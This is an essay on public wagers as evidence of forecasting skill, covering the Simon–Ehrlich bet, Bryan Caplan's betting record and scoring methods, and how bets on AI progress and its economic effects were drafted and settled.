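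Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak later worked out who would have won the bets, in a two-part paper that Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call, and Simon would have lost $10,000 overall. With more recent data the count becomes nine to three, again with three uncertain, partly because AIDS deaths rose as predicted and then fell sharply. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won almost everything. World life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. Much depended on the wording. For fish, Ehrlich and Schneider proposed the ocean catch per person, while Simon wanted to include fish farming, and by his measure consumption per person rose by 7%.

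Caplan sees the list as a triumph for betting. Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation but was now predicting more carbon dioxide and more inequality, and Caplan concludes that even the prospect of a bet made him reasonable. The list does show that Ehrlich wouldn't offer to bet on his most dramatic claims. But anyone who can choose the propositions will choose safe ones, whatever else they believe. Ehrlich's own account, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever*, suggests tactics more than a change of mind. He and his wife called the offer "betting foolishness" and hoped it would make Simon retract, pay money to environmental charities, or look like a blusterer.

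Readers of Bet On It argued that reputation also complicated a second bet. Ehrlich had already lost once, so a second loss would have done his reputation little further harm, and a win would have restored much of it. Simon, having won, had more to lose than to gain. One reader thought Ehrlich would happily have accepted an expected loss of $10,000 for a 10% chance of not going down in history as the man who lost. If these readers are right, the offer and the refusal reveal little about what either man expected.

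Caplan says Simon did not break the norm, because a bet is meaningful only if both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts, and anyone can propose terms that no sensible opponent would accept. Caplan is clearly right about some of the 15 measures. Carbon dioxide, for example, had been rising for decades, and Simon's theory never required it to fall. If Simon thought it 95% likely to keep rising, he would have expected to lose $900 on a $1,000 bet at even odds.

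Simon's refusal to bet on AIDS deaths and grain per person is harder to excuse. He had said "any trend", both measures clearly concern human welfare, and mortality was on his own list of acceptable measures. Under Caplan's oath he could refine his claim instead of betting, and he in effect did so by naming the measures he preferred. But he never made them into a formal counteroffer or said that his original challenge had been too broad. He only just kept within the oath, and his challenge was the kind of loose claim the norm is supposed to discourage.

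### A model for bets on catastrophe

The winner of the 1980 bet was clear because both sides had publicly agreed to a written contract that specified published prices, an official measure of inflation and an end date. Ehrlich paid within two weeks of that date. Later bettors copied the arrangement. The journalist John Tierney, who had written about the wager for the New York Times, bet the oil analyst Matt Simmons in 2005 about whether oil would average $200 a barrel in 2010, and won. Simon himself bet a forestry professor, David South, in 1996 that timber would get cheaper over the next five years. When he saw that he was losing, he conceded early and paid in 1997.

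The arguments continued after the bets were settled. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* describes how the dispute over oil went on after Simmons lost. Meadows, an environmental scientist, tells of an optimist, Ellsaesser, who lost a $100 bet on rising temperatures to the climate scientist James Hansen when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on record. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion hadn't changed.

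After losing, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that everything is going well so far. For metals, this was mostly an excuse. If the world were running out of copper, the price should rise for years before the copper was gone, so a bet on the price could show which of them was wrong long before any disaster. But the comparison fits a catastrophe that arrives with little warning. Somebody who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone can also expect rising incomes and better medicine until shortly before it happens, and so can agree with an optimist about those trends without giving up the claim. To bet on such a claim, the two sides have to find a proxy, an earlier event to which they assign different probabilities.

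The wager also assumed that both men would be alive when it ended. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, by the economist David Henderson, gives this as the reason people rarely bet on the long run. Simon died in 1998, six years before the rematch would have ended. An estate can still pay a dead man's debts, though, and a sharp rise in metal prices would not have prevented Ehrlich from being paid. A pessimist who bets on human extinction can collect only if the optimist pays in advance.

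## What a long betting record shows about judgment

Simon won one famous bet, perhaps only because he picked a good decade. Luck is a less convincing explanation when someone keeps winning. By the time of his April 2023 interview for the Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets that had come due. He had won nine by April 2016 and 20 by January 2020. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he was still unbeaten in March 2024.

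He will probably lose two of his open bets. One is about whether AI can pass his exams, and in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning it. The other is about global temperatures and runs until the end of 2029.

### The bets and their terms

Most of Caplan's bets are for $100 or less, at even odds. The table shows seven that he won. Six are from his April 2016 list, and the one on Elizabeth Warren is from a later post (Caplan 2020).

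| Caplan bet that | He risked | To win | His break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Paul would not be the next US president | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |
| US inflation would not pass 5% before the end of 2015 | $100 | $3 | 97% |
| Elizabeth Warren would not be elected president | $100 | $50 | 67% |
| No large country would leave the EU before 2020 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Petrol would cost $3 or less in January 2018, in 2008 dollars | $100 | $100 | 50% |
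| The share of young Americans at four-year colleges would not fall by more than a tenth in ten years | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| US unemployment would fall below 5% by September 2033 | $1 | $10 | 9% |

Caplan made the college bet with David Henderson, his co-blogger. In 2009, 29.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were enrolled at four-year colleges. Caplan would win if the 2019 figure was at least 26.7%, and it was 30.4%. He thought the bet had another year to run until Henderson (2022) told him in *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* that he had won.

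The EU bet was much closer. The writer Mark Steyn had called an official US forecast that the EU would collapse by 2020 "a rather cautious estimate". In 2008 Caplan offered to bet him $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would "officially withdraw" before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did Henderson, who had made no such forecast but thought Caplan's terms were too generous.

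When Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, Steyn declared victory. Several friends advised Caplan to concede, and a reader of his post (Caplan 2016) told him he had lost. Caplan refused, because the referendum was only advisory and he had put the word "officially" in the terms to cover this kind of delay. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so Steyn lost the bet by 30 days.

Steyn paid up gracefully. In a passage Caplan later quoted, he wrote that Caplan had won the money "fair and square" and credited him with foreseeing that any attempt to leave the EU would meet a long series of obstacles. Caplan was gracious too, saying in *I Win My EU Bet* (2020) that he was unlucky that David Cameron called a referendum at all, and then lucky three times in a row.

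If the bet had run for another month, Caplan's record would have been 19–1 instead of 20–0. That loss would have been very weak evidence about the original argument, because Steyn had expected the EU to collapse and it had not. A commenter on one of Caplan's posts called the departure of one member "a very bad proxy" for collapse. A tally of wins and losses has all the faults of the criteria used to resolve the bets, and here a poor criterion nearly gave the win to Steyn, whose forecast was much further from the truth.

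### Twenty-three wins in a row

In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the worse player may win by luck, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He thinks someone who wins ten bets out of ten "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

If Caplan has the same chance p of winning each bet, and the bets are independent, his chance of winning all 23 is p²³. The table also shows his chance of winning at least 23 out of 25. His record will be 23 out of 25 if he loses the two bets that are going badly and no other bet comes due first.

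| Chance of winning each bet | Wins all 23 | Wins at least 23 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 103,000 |
| 80% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 54% |
| 95% | 31% | 87% |

So luck does not explain Caplan's record. In a January 2020 Econlib post, Sumner also considered whether Caplan might stand out only because he was the lucky one among many bettors. Among tens of millions of stock investors, a few dozen will have million-to-one runs by chance. But very few public intellectuals have made 20 bets and reported them all, so Caplan was not singled out from a similarly large group.

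The bets are not fully independent, though. At least four of his wins were about US unemployment or inflation in the years after the 2008 crash, and anyone who judged that recovery correctly was likely to win all four. In *What a Bet Shows*, a reader of Caplan (2017) complained instead that fourteen wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of fourteen. Wins on scattered subjects are better evidence of general good sense. Fourteen wins on unemployment would be better evidence that Caplan understands unemployment, but they might all come from one theory that happened to suit the period.

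The bottom row of the table is awkward for Caplan because a 95% chance of winning each bet makes his streak about 52 times as likely as an 80% chance does. The longer he goes without losing, the more reason we have to think that he mostly bets on near-certainties. That is fine if other people would have called those bets uncertain, but we can't tell from the tally whether they would have.

### Judging wins by the odds

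Knowing the odds helps somewhat in interpreting a record of wins. Suppose a man makes 23 bets on events that each have a 95% chance of happening, risking $95 to win $5 each time. He has a 31% chance of winning them all, but on average he makes no money, because the odds already reflect how likely the events are. If he bet on the same events at even odds, his list of wins would look the same, but he would expect to gain $90 for every $100 he staked.

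A win is therefore more impressive when the break-even probability is low. Caplan's win over Ron Paul's supporter at 200:1 is almost no evidence of good judgment. His win over Cowen on unemployment is strong evidence, because if Cowen's odds had been fair, Caplan would have had only a one-in-eleven chance of winning, which is lower than the one-in-eight chance of winning three bets in a row at fair even odds.

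But Cowen offered the odds, and they may have been terrible. One commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, was amazed that Cowen had offered them for a period as long as twenty years. Winning a bet shows that you knew better than the person who accepted the odds, but to show that you knew better than informed people in general, you would have to win at the odds they would have given.

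### Choosing bets and opponents

Sumner comes closest to supplying those odds. He looked through Caplan's first 20 bets and found that he would have taken Caplan's side in most of them. If he were a betting man, he would have expected to win about 16, simply because Caplan's position was usually more sensible. He also identified a few bets that Caplan could easily have lost, such as the petrol bet, which might have gone the other way without the fracking boom.

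Sixteen wins out of 20 means an average chance of 80% per bet. At that average, Caplan's chance of winning all 20 was about 1 in 87, and lower if some bets were harder than others. Even so, Sumner calls the record "extraordinary", and it is, but odds of 1 in 87 are much better than the one in a million he gives for coin tosses.

Gelman thinks Caplan shows good judgment about "what pitches to swing at". People come to him with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. The writer Richard Hanania similarly suggested under Sumner's post that Caplan might just be very good at spotting bullshit. Caplan's record differs from a tennis ranking in this respect, because tennis players have to face whoever the draw gives them. A ranking would mean much less if the top player could spend the year looking for opponents who had never played.

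For example, Steve Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination. When Caplan (2016) reported winning, a reader noted that a prediction market would have given Pearlstein far better odds. In a market with enough informed traders, somebody would profit by correcting such a price. Gelman's point about missing "smart money" is that private bets have no such traders, and that people often make them for fun or to make a point, which costs little when the stake is $50.

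A trader commenting on Sumner's post asked whether Caplan's record would be more impressive if he had risked serious money in open markets, and Sumner agreed that it would. Market prices are a demanding standard. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in which events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The study found systematic errors in some important areas. Still, someone who made money against those prices for years would have given much stronger evidence of good judgment than someone who beat Pearlstein.

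Gelman also warns that we hear about some bets and not others. Caplan's 23–0 record would mean nothing if he could leave out his losses. Caplan has a good answer, because he published a full inventory while most of his bets were still open (Caplan 2010), and did so again in 2016. Ten of the 13 open bets on the 2016 list have since come due, and by his count he won all ten. The chance of that would be 1 in 1,024 if each bet were a coin toss, and about 11% if he had an 80% chance of winning each one.

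Caplan tallied this record himself, and readers have questioned two of the bets. They asked whether Raphael Franck, who bet on deaths from riots and terrorism in France, had ever dropped his claim to have won, and whether anyone had accepted the bet on bank bailouts that Caplan lists as a win. Neither case would change his overall record much.

The inventories can't show which bets Caplan turned down. The Bettor's Oath limits his freedom to refuse bets on his own claims, but he can choose which of other people's claims to challenge. When a reader offered him three bets on American politics in 2020, another reader replied that Caplan doesn't bet on such close questions.

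A perfect record may be a sign of too much caution. One reader pointed out under *I Win My EU Bet* that a bettor who stakes $100 at even odds and goes 50–10 earns $4,000, while one who goes 20–0 earns $2,000. Caplan had come to value his streak for its own sake, though he wasn't trying to maximise his winnings. He admits he spent "far too much time" in the last two years of the EU bet wondering if he could save it, and says he will remember that before he bets again. If that makes him avoid close questions, we will learn less about his judgment from his future wins than from his past ones.

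### Betting against drama

Caplan writes in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* that he starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting with Cowen, he looked at unemployment figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble the past. He also looks for people who state dramatic claims as literal truth. He told the Guardian that he is "almost always betting against drama", because people like to say exciting things and the world usually isn't that exciting.

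This fits the evidence well, and it is closer to his critics' view than it may seem. Both sides think he wins by finding people who exaggerate, but they disagree about how much credit he deserves for it. I would give him a fair amount, because many clever people took the other side of these bets, and he repeatedly spotted their mistake in advance and said so publicly.

The method's weakness is that it fails when something dramatic happens. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman bet Bryan Caplan that the average global temperature for 2015–2029 would be more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Caplan asked for 2:1 odds and Bauman gave him 3:1, staking $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33. Tabarrok joined Caplan's side at 5:1. According to Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (2026), the first 11 years averaged 0.33°C above the bet's threshold.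 For Caplan to win, the remaining four years would have to average about 1.24°C cooler than those 11.

At 3:1 Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so losing won't prove he was foolish to accept. But he seems to have broken his own rule. In *Bauman Climate Bet Bleg*, he cited a report in The Economist that warming had slowed to 0.04°C a decade between 1998 and 2013, from 0.18°C in the 1990s. The long-run record showed a rising trend, and the pause was the latest news. He followed the rule on the exam bet, and later conceded that "base rates have clearly failed me". His wins are good evidence that he can recognise exaggeration when things carry on much as before, but weaker evidence that he can recognise the exceptions, and the people who argue with him about AI think AI is one.

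### Bets and scored probabilities

A forecaster who publishes many probabilities builds a different kind of record. People usually score it by averaging the Brier penalties, which are the squared differences between forecasts and results. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose Nora and Tom each forecast ten events. Nora gives every event a 95% chance and Tom gives every event 70%. When an event happens, Nora's penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025, and Tom's is 0.3², or 0.09. When an event doesn't happen, Nora's penalty is 0.95², or 0.9025, and Tom's is 0.7², or 0.49.

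| | Nora's Brier score | Tom's Brier score | Record of either at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten happen | 0.09 | 0.13 | 9–1 |
| Seven of the ten happen | 0.27 | 0.21 | 7–3 |

Nora scores better if nine events happen and worse if only seven do, because she would then have been far too confident. If they had bet on the events at even odds, they would have taken the same side every time and finished with the same record. Caplan's list has the same gap. His Brier score for his 23 wins would be 0.0025 if he privately gave himself a 95% chance on each and 0.16 if he gave himself 60%, and the bets don't show which is closer.

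Brier scores don't account for how hard the questions were. The blogger behind Entropic Thoughts scored 0.21 in one 2025 forecasting contest and 0.12 in another, largely because the second had easier questions. In two quarterly contests in 2024, scores of 0.20 and 0.15 earned almost the same place, 17th out of 1,002 and 16th out of 760. A score therefore means little without other people's scores on the same questions. Contests make that comparison easy, and they give forecasters less choice of questions than Caplan has. But a forecaster can get an excellent score on questions about which everyone agrees, whereas every bet on Caplan's list needed someone willing to bet against him.

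### Other economists' records

Few economists have records long enough to compare with Caplan's. In 2024 Bauman made a second public bet, with Zeke Hausfather and Nick van Osdol, that the world's use of coal, oil, gas and fossil fuels overall will reach new peaks in 2030 or 2031. He has staked $800 in total, but the four questions are so closely related that he could win or lose most of them together. An honest record may also need a category for unclear results. *A list of all my bets*, the complete list kept by the blog Nintil, marks one result as "unclear" because an AI system beat professional StarCraft players but may have done so only by issuing commands faster than they could.

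The Prediction Archive, a newer project, uses AI to collect public predictions going back decades and check how they turned out, which gives people a record whether or not they bet. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to find himself ranked first in the world. Caplan had been more accurate but had made fewer predictions, while Cowen had made many more and was only somewhat less accurate.

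The archive ranks people by the Wilson score, which allows for the greater uncertainty of a short record. In its usual form, it is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of predictions that someone gets right. For a perfect record of n predictions it comes to

n / (n + 3.84),

so 23 out of 23 scores 86%. Someone who got 900 out of 1,000 right would score 88% and rank higher. The formula ignores how difficult the predictions were, and Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes counts remarks about current events as predictions.

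Caplan says in *What a Bet Shows* that busy people need some way to rank pundits by accuracy and should start by ignoring those who won't bet. He compares such pundits to self-proclaimed tennis champions who have never played in public. Cowen generally refuses to bet, but he has made far more public predictions than the archive's top-ranked player and has been only somewhat less accurate.

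## Why AI disagreements are hard to turn into bets

Caplan mostly bets on things somebody already measures, such as unemployment, petrol prices and election results. People who argue about AI often disagree about things nobody measures, such as how suddenly machines will overtake humans or whether the economy will stay "normal", so they have to agree on a measurable proxy before they can bet. This can be hard even for people who like betting and know each other's views well.

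### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky had a long written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Both thought advanced AI might kill everyone, but they disagreed about the years leading up to that. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress, with heavy investment and much faster economic growth before AI became that dangerous. Yudkowsky thought progress could be sudden, so the economy might look almost ordinary until shortly before the end.

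Yudkowsky and Christiano searched for events to which they gave clearly different probabilities. Yudkowsky named several that seemed more likely in the future Christiano expected than in the one he expected himself. He listed three of them in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post Christiano published in February 2022: average programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends.

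The first two didn't lead to bets, because Christiano didn't expect many $10 million programmers either and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after the most dangerous period. He was happy to bet on economic growth, and suggested a threshold of about 10% a year for four years. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for the economy to meet that threshold, for example if it grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano himself called these terms unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case he would have little use for the money.

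Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions of his own. Christiano reported that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

### The Olympiad forecast

The one clear difference Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, first said that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and put the chance of gold at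 16% or more.

Christiano called these published probabilities a bet, but neither man staked any money. If they had bet at the midpoint of their probabilities, 12%, with $100 in the pot, Yudkowsky would have put up $12 and Christiano $88. Each would have expected to gain $4 after waiting almost four years.

Their wording also differed. Yudkowsky gave his 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano gave his 8% to an AI built before the contest and working within its time limits. The 2025 contest was in July, so if a company had built a system in October that solved the July problems, each man could have said that his own forecast was right. The title of Manifold's market on the same forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, changed in July 2024 from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", which was closer to Yudkowsky's version.

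Christiano posted a long clarification there in 2025, before the contest. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but would give no partial credit for incomplete solutions. The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and it couldn't make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best one. If it announced a result within a week, he would assume it had followed these rules unless there were clear signs otherwise. He thought he would have given about a 10% chance to a looser version that allowed attempts on the July problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that version, Christiano would find the claim reasonable but conclude that they "just weren't predicting the same event". He invited Yudkowsky to explain how he would judge the result.

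The difference in wording did not matter in the end. Within a week of the exam, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Manifold's rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge the result. A commenter on the 2022 post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", so Christiano's own confirmation settled the question against him.

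Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. He was right to doubt that an AI would solve it, but he got no credit relative to Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it.

### What the gold medals were worth as evidence

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who started out trusting them equally should therefore raise their probability that Yudkowsky was the better guide to

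0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08),

or about 67%. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, since a bit is a factor of two. It is about as much as Simon's win over Ehrlich was worth by the rough calculation given earlier. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. On the looser version, with Christiano at 10%, Yudkowsky's factor would have been 1.6.

The credit also depends on what Yudkowsky believed. "At least 16%" is a lower limit, and Christiano urged him to state a higher number if he had one, which would earn Christiano more credit if no AI won gold. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, the factor would have been five.

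Even a factor of two may be too large. One commenter suggested a factor closer to 1.05, partly because neither man had put much work into the question. Another pointed out that the result compares a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose general picture of AI is right. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. Someone else thought most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. If so, a person could easily have made the better forecast without sharing any of Yudkowsky's unusual views.

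Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. For that, a gold would have to be about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff is sudden as if it is gradual. But in the same post he explained why the forecast hardly tested their deeper disagreement. He expected gradual progress on crowded and profitable problems. Few people had invested in AI theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so his view implied little about how fast it would improve.

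The second argument is more convincing, especially because Google's gold medal came a year after a silver. Its 2024 system scored 28 points, and the next one scored 35. That is fast, and Christiano said that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. But going from silver to gold in a year is not an obvious example of a sudden jump. The result is good evidence that AI got better at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but weak evidence about whether AI progress will be sudden.

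Luck played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had five easy or medium problems and one exceptionally hard one, while a more typical contest has two hard problems. The systems solved the first five, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and failed on the sixth. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, because at least one of the four possible contests was likely to suit a machine. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted having "lost track" of what the original disagreement was.

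### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

Yudkowsky and Christiano ended up with one narrow proxy, while deBoer tried to cover the whole economy. In February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander $5,000, apparently at even odds, that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. He chose economic statistics because he thought people could endlessly reinterpret terms like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander* reproduces his terms, under which he would win only if all 17 conditions held on 14 February 2029.

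| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no single occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
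| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35%; five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; real median pay in computing and mathematics down by at most 60%; graduates' pay premium at least 30% |
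| Inequality | Gini coefficient below 0.60; top 1% receive less than 35% of income; top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits are very wide. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years, or unemployment could reach 17%, and deBoer would still win. In a comment under Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that he had found it difficult to choose thresholds that some other catastrophe wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

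The condition about occupational categories is much easier to break. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US employment figures, sorts workers into 23 major groups and more than 800 narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. Suppose each category has a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs within three years. The chance that at least one category does is about 2% with 23 groups, but 55% with 800 occupations. One Manifold trader thought interpreters and translators were already vulnerable. The economist Arnold Kling, who otherwise gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, warned that deBoer could lose because some tiny occupation had shrunk from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform* on LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

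Manifold traders also put deBoer's overall chance of winning at 60% in February 2026. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where traders bet on each condition separately, they gave the one about occupations a 71% chance of holding. If that condition were independent of the others, deleting it would have raised deBoer's chance to about 85%. Even with no weak condition, his chance would be only 60% if each of the 17 conditions had a 97% chance of holding and all were independent. In practice the conditions are related, since a single crash or boom could break several at once, so his overall chance is higher than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

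One trader refused to bet because the terms could let either side win when the evidence favored the other. Growth just inside deBoer's limits would be extraordinary and would support Alexander's view, but deBoer would win. Alexander could also win if a single occupation collapsed in an otherwise normal economy.

### Alexander's counteroffer

Alexander turned down the three-year bet but offered deBoer "the same bet for 2036". In his reply, quoted in the blog post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s, and he thought AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. As of 18 February, they had not agreed on terms.

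TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that in an interview that day, deBoer treated the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He had some reason to expect Alexander to accept, because Alexander had helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. But someone whose median date for AGI is the early 2030s should not bet at even odds on an economic upheaval by February 2029. The challenge would have suited Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, much better, because he had predicted that same week that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

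Longer odds might have made the three-year version acceptable to both men. Suppose Alexander thought there was a 25% chance that at least one condition would fail, and deBoer thought there was a 5% chance. If Alexander had bet $750 on a failure against deBoer's $4,250, each would have expected to gain $500.

Alexander's ten-year version would have needed new thresholds, because deBoer had chosen his for three years and could have lost the longer bet because of an ordinary boom. Over ten years, a 35% rise in GDP is only 3% a year, and a 20% rise in productivity is 1.8% a year. The US economy exceeded both rates in the 1990s, when the S&P 500 also rose by more than 225%.

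### Drafting faults and the cost of fixing them

In both negotiations, the proposed proxies were a problem because their outcomes might not show whether the claim was true. An AI can win a gold medal whether progress is sudden or gradual, and AI may be able to do most jobs years before employers use it for them. Later in 2026 Alexander estimated capability and adoption separately. He gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would be doing half of them within three years. When a reader offered him 3:1 odds on a collapse in employment, as if the first estimate were the chance of a collapse, others multiplied the two estimates and got about 6%.

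It helps to use several proxies. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, for example, listed several AI milestones in a 2022 bet offer. It also helps if both sides write down beforehand how far each result would change their minds, as Christiano did. Both steps take time, and extra proxies add little if they all measure the same thing. The AI 2027 team later complained that most of the bets people offered them were really the same bet.

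Careful wording helps less when two views agree until late. If Yudkowsky and Christiano expect similar things until shortly before a catastrophe, no wording can create an early disagreement. They can only bet on events where their probabilities differ a little, so each result will be weak evidence. It would take seven independent results, each doubling the odds that the same person is right, to move an onlooker from 50% to 99%. They could instead bet on later events, where their views diverge more, but that would lock up money for years, and the loser may be unable or unwilling to pay.

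DeBoer could have avoided the problem of compound conditions by splitting his $5,000 into 17 bets of about $294. One failed condition would then have cost him very little. But the two men might have ended up with a 12–5 result and no agreement about who had been right, and a single rise in inequality could have counted four times. Another option is to bet on one number. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a contract whose parties include the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, depends only on growth in US GDP per person. The bet is therefore easier to settle, but an upheaval that destroyed jobs without raising output would not affect the result.

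One of deBoer's readers suggested that the condition about occupations count only categories with at least a million jobs. That would have protected deBoer from random changes in small occupations, but the bet would have ignored translators even if AI had replaced nearly all of them.

Any bet on official statistics also depends on someone continuing to publish them. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, the BLS could not carry out its household survey, so it never published an unemployment rate for October. DeBoer's terms had a related problem, since he wanted to pay out on the same day the conditions had to hold. The unemployment rate for February normally comes out in March, and the Census Bureau usually publishes household income for each year the following September. A careful contract names the exact statistic and which revision of it counts, sets a settlement date after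 publication, and provides a substitute in case the series ends. These terms make the contract longer, and using the substitute could change who wins the bet.

Finally, the people who announce or judge a result may have an interest in it. Google and OpenAI both wanted a gold medal, and Christiano was willing to accept a company's own grading. Manifold's rule would also have let Yudkowsky settle the market in his own favor. A neutral judge named in advance would avoid this, but somebody has to find one who understands the subject and probably pay them. Bettors can instead let only the person who stands to lose declare the result, as Christiano in effect did. This is cheaper, but it depends on the loser's honesty and becomes riskier as the stakes grow.

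## Bets on what AI can do, and how they were settled

Christiano had no money at stake when he confirmed a result that went against him, but other people have done the same at a financial cost. In two of the best-known bets on AI, the side that expected slow progress made an *early concession*, meaning admitting defeat, and usually paying, before the terms require it. Both concessions came years before the deadline and before the event had clearly happened.

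### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong user wrote that there was more than a 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this a strong overstatement. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven events would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at 3:1 in their own favour. The table lists the seven events and Barnett's later opinion of each as a test.

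| Milestone | Barnett in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Training runs were doubling in size every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
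| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at near-human speed | Still a good choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, bet $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 version, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett thought he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

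These odds annoyed some readers. One objected that the original poster had claimed a 30% chance of danger, and that a person could believe this and still sensibly refuse both bets. Barnett replied that AI would pass these milestones well before it became dangerous, so anyone who expected danger soon should think the milestones very likely. His argument was reasonable for the benchmarks, but the original poster thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely in the future he had imagined, because an AI could be brilliant at software and still unable to drive. Another reader complained about the return. Helm-Burger could gain 33% in nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year, which is less than people usually expect from shares.

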